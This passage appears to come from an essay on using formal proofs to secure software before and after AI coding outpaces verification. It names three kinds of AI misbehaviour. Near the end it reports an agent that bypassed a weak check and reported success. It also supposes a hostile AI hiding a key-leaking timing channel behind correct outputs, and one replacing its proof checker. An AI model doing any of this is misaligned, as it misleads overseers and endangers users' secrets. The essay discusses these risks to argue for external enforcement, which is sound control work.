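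Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but not the conclusion. He replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose safety they can prove. He added that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable models and design rules for their own fields. Omohundro expects AI to produce systems with safety proofs quickly and cheaply, and wants people to prepare for that. He also expects a difficult transition, with older systems open to attack until people replace them.

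The point about design is a good one for machines. The owner of the vaccine store can add a second door and thicker walls to make sure the limit on w holds, instead of hoping that it does. But nobody designed the human body or public opinion, so the reply doesn't help with viruses or misinformation. The appeal to physics is weaker, because knowing the equations doesn't give us the starting data or the computing power to solve them for trillions of cells.

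Engineers can sometimes replace a specification that is impossible to prove with one that covers only software. They can't prove that a synthesiser will never make anything harmful, but they could prove that its software rejects every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. Biologists then have to keep the list up to date, and a new virus could still get past it. One reader of the exchange, a keen supporter of software that comes with proofs, said such a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but thought the larger claims wildly unrealistic.

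Dickson's argument is therefore a strong objection to the full version of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, but a very weak one to verifying libxml or capping how much data leaves a data centre.

### Six months or three years

Estimates of proof-writing's lead over software design range from about zero to more than 15 months. A six-month lead is therefore plausible, but a three-year lead would require the gap to be near the top of that range or to grow.

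If proofs become easy to produce, the number of people who can approve specifications may limit how fast software can be verified. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes a two- to three-month online course for software engineers, which would also teach them to tell useful proofs from worthless ones. Suppose 100 people train for two months and then each review 100 lines of specification a day, with two people checking every line. Together they would approve 5,000 lines a day, so a specification the size of seL4's (4,900 lines) would take them about a day.

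Specifications also change. If the group can approve C lines a year, and a fraction c of the approved lines needs another review each year, the number of lines that are up to date after t years is

(C/c)(1 − e^(−ct))

Here C is 1.25 million, and the last row of the table assumes that c is one fifth.

| | Six months | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Working days left after training | 85 | 710 |
| Specifications approved, if none change | 87 | 724 |
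| Specifications up to date, if a fifth of the lines change each year | 84 | 553 |

Maintenance takes up little of the group's capacity in the first six months, but a quarter of it over three years. The group could never keep more than about 1,275 specifications up to date, because updating that many would take all its time. These figures are invented, and the group may well write kernel specifications more slowly than 100 lines a day. At ten lines a day, it would finish only eight or nine in six months.

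Proofs need maintenance too, though AI can do most of that work. In the xv6 project, an automatic job continually rechecks the proofs and lists every axiom that the final theorem depends on. Anyone who changes the kernel finds out quickly if a proof has stopped working. A person must still approve any change to the final theorem.

Users also have to install the verified version. Suppose that every three months, half of the remaining users update. If engineers release a verified library four months into a six-month lead, 37% of users will have it when the lead ends. With a three-year lead, nearly everyone who ever updates will have it. But some routers and factory controllers never receive updates, and replacing them takes years.

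For a six-month effort, it makes sense to choose software that updates automatically and properties that need little review. Browsers and phones use many of the libraries that already have fuzz tests. Provers could start immediately on the 29 libraries for which Lim and colleagues have written verification harnesses. A cap on outgoing data is another good candidate, because the equipment is simple and its owner can install it without anyone's permission.

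With three years, engineers could also redesign systems to make them easier to verify, as Omohundro suggests. They could put old, unverifiable programs inside verified boundaries, replace the worst ones, and fix the mistakes that users find in the first specifications. A new chip usually takes years to design and manufacture, so with a shorter lead, a proof of a whole chip would have little practical use unless the chip was already on sale.

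Much of this work can start before the lead begins. People can already write and review specifications, agree on which properties matter, and train reviewers. The student who wrote the January 2025 post about alignment theory learned how long this takes after finding that the definitions needed for the proposed questions didn't exist. Tolmach and Klaus note that a formal model is useful before anyone proves anything about it, because engineers can test the real program against it. Money spent on specifications therefore isn't wasted if reliable provers arrive late.

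### If there is no lead time

Proofs remain useful even if AI learns to design software before it learns to verify it, or at the same time. Whether a proof passes a checker doesn't depend on who wrote it, so people can use a program from an AI system they don't trust if the program comes with a checked proof of the properties they care about. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to handwritten code.

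*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with security software. AI agents wrote programs in SPARK, a language designed for verification, along with the contracts and other material the prover needed. The method produced a collection of verified programs that run without an operating system, but some defects remained despite the proofs. One encoder was correct for only a single choice of parameters, and a routine for deriving keys passed every check with values in the wrong order. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

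Nothing suggests that these agents meant to hide the defects, but a hostile system could look for such gaps. It might write an encryption routine that returns the right output for every input but takes slightly longer when a bit of the secret key is 1. An attacker who measured the time could work out the key. A proof that only covers the outputs would not rule this out. People who distrust the system therefore need stricter specifications than people who expect only honest mistakes, and they can't simply ask the same system to write those specifications.

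Rewriting an existing program is easier to supervise than writing a new one, because the original can serve as the specification. According to Ammann, Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Nobody could review code at that speed for long, but if an AI system also proves that the new version behaves like the old one, people only need to check the definition of "behaves like", which they can reuse for the next program.

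Requiring software to come with a proof protects no one if the AI system can install software without one, or replace the proof checker with a more lenient one. A mechanism outside the system's control has to enforce that requirement before people let the system work unsupervised. This mechanism would be much smaller than an operating system, and engineers could verify it with existing methods.
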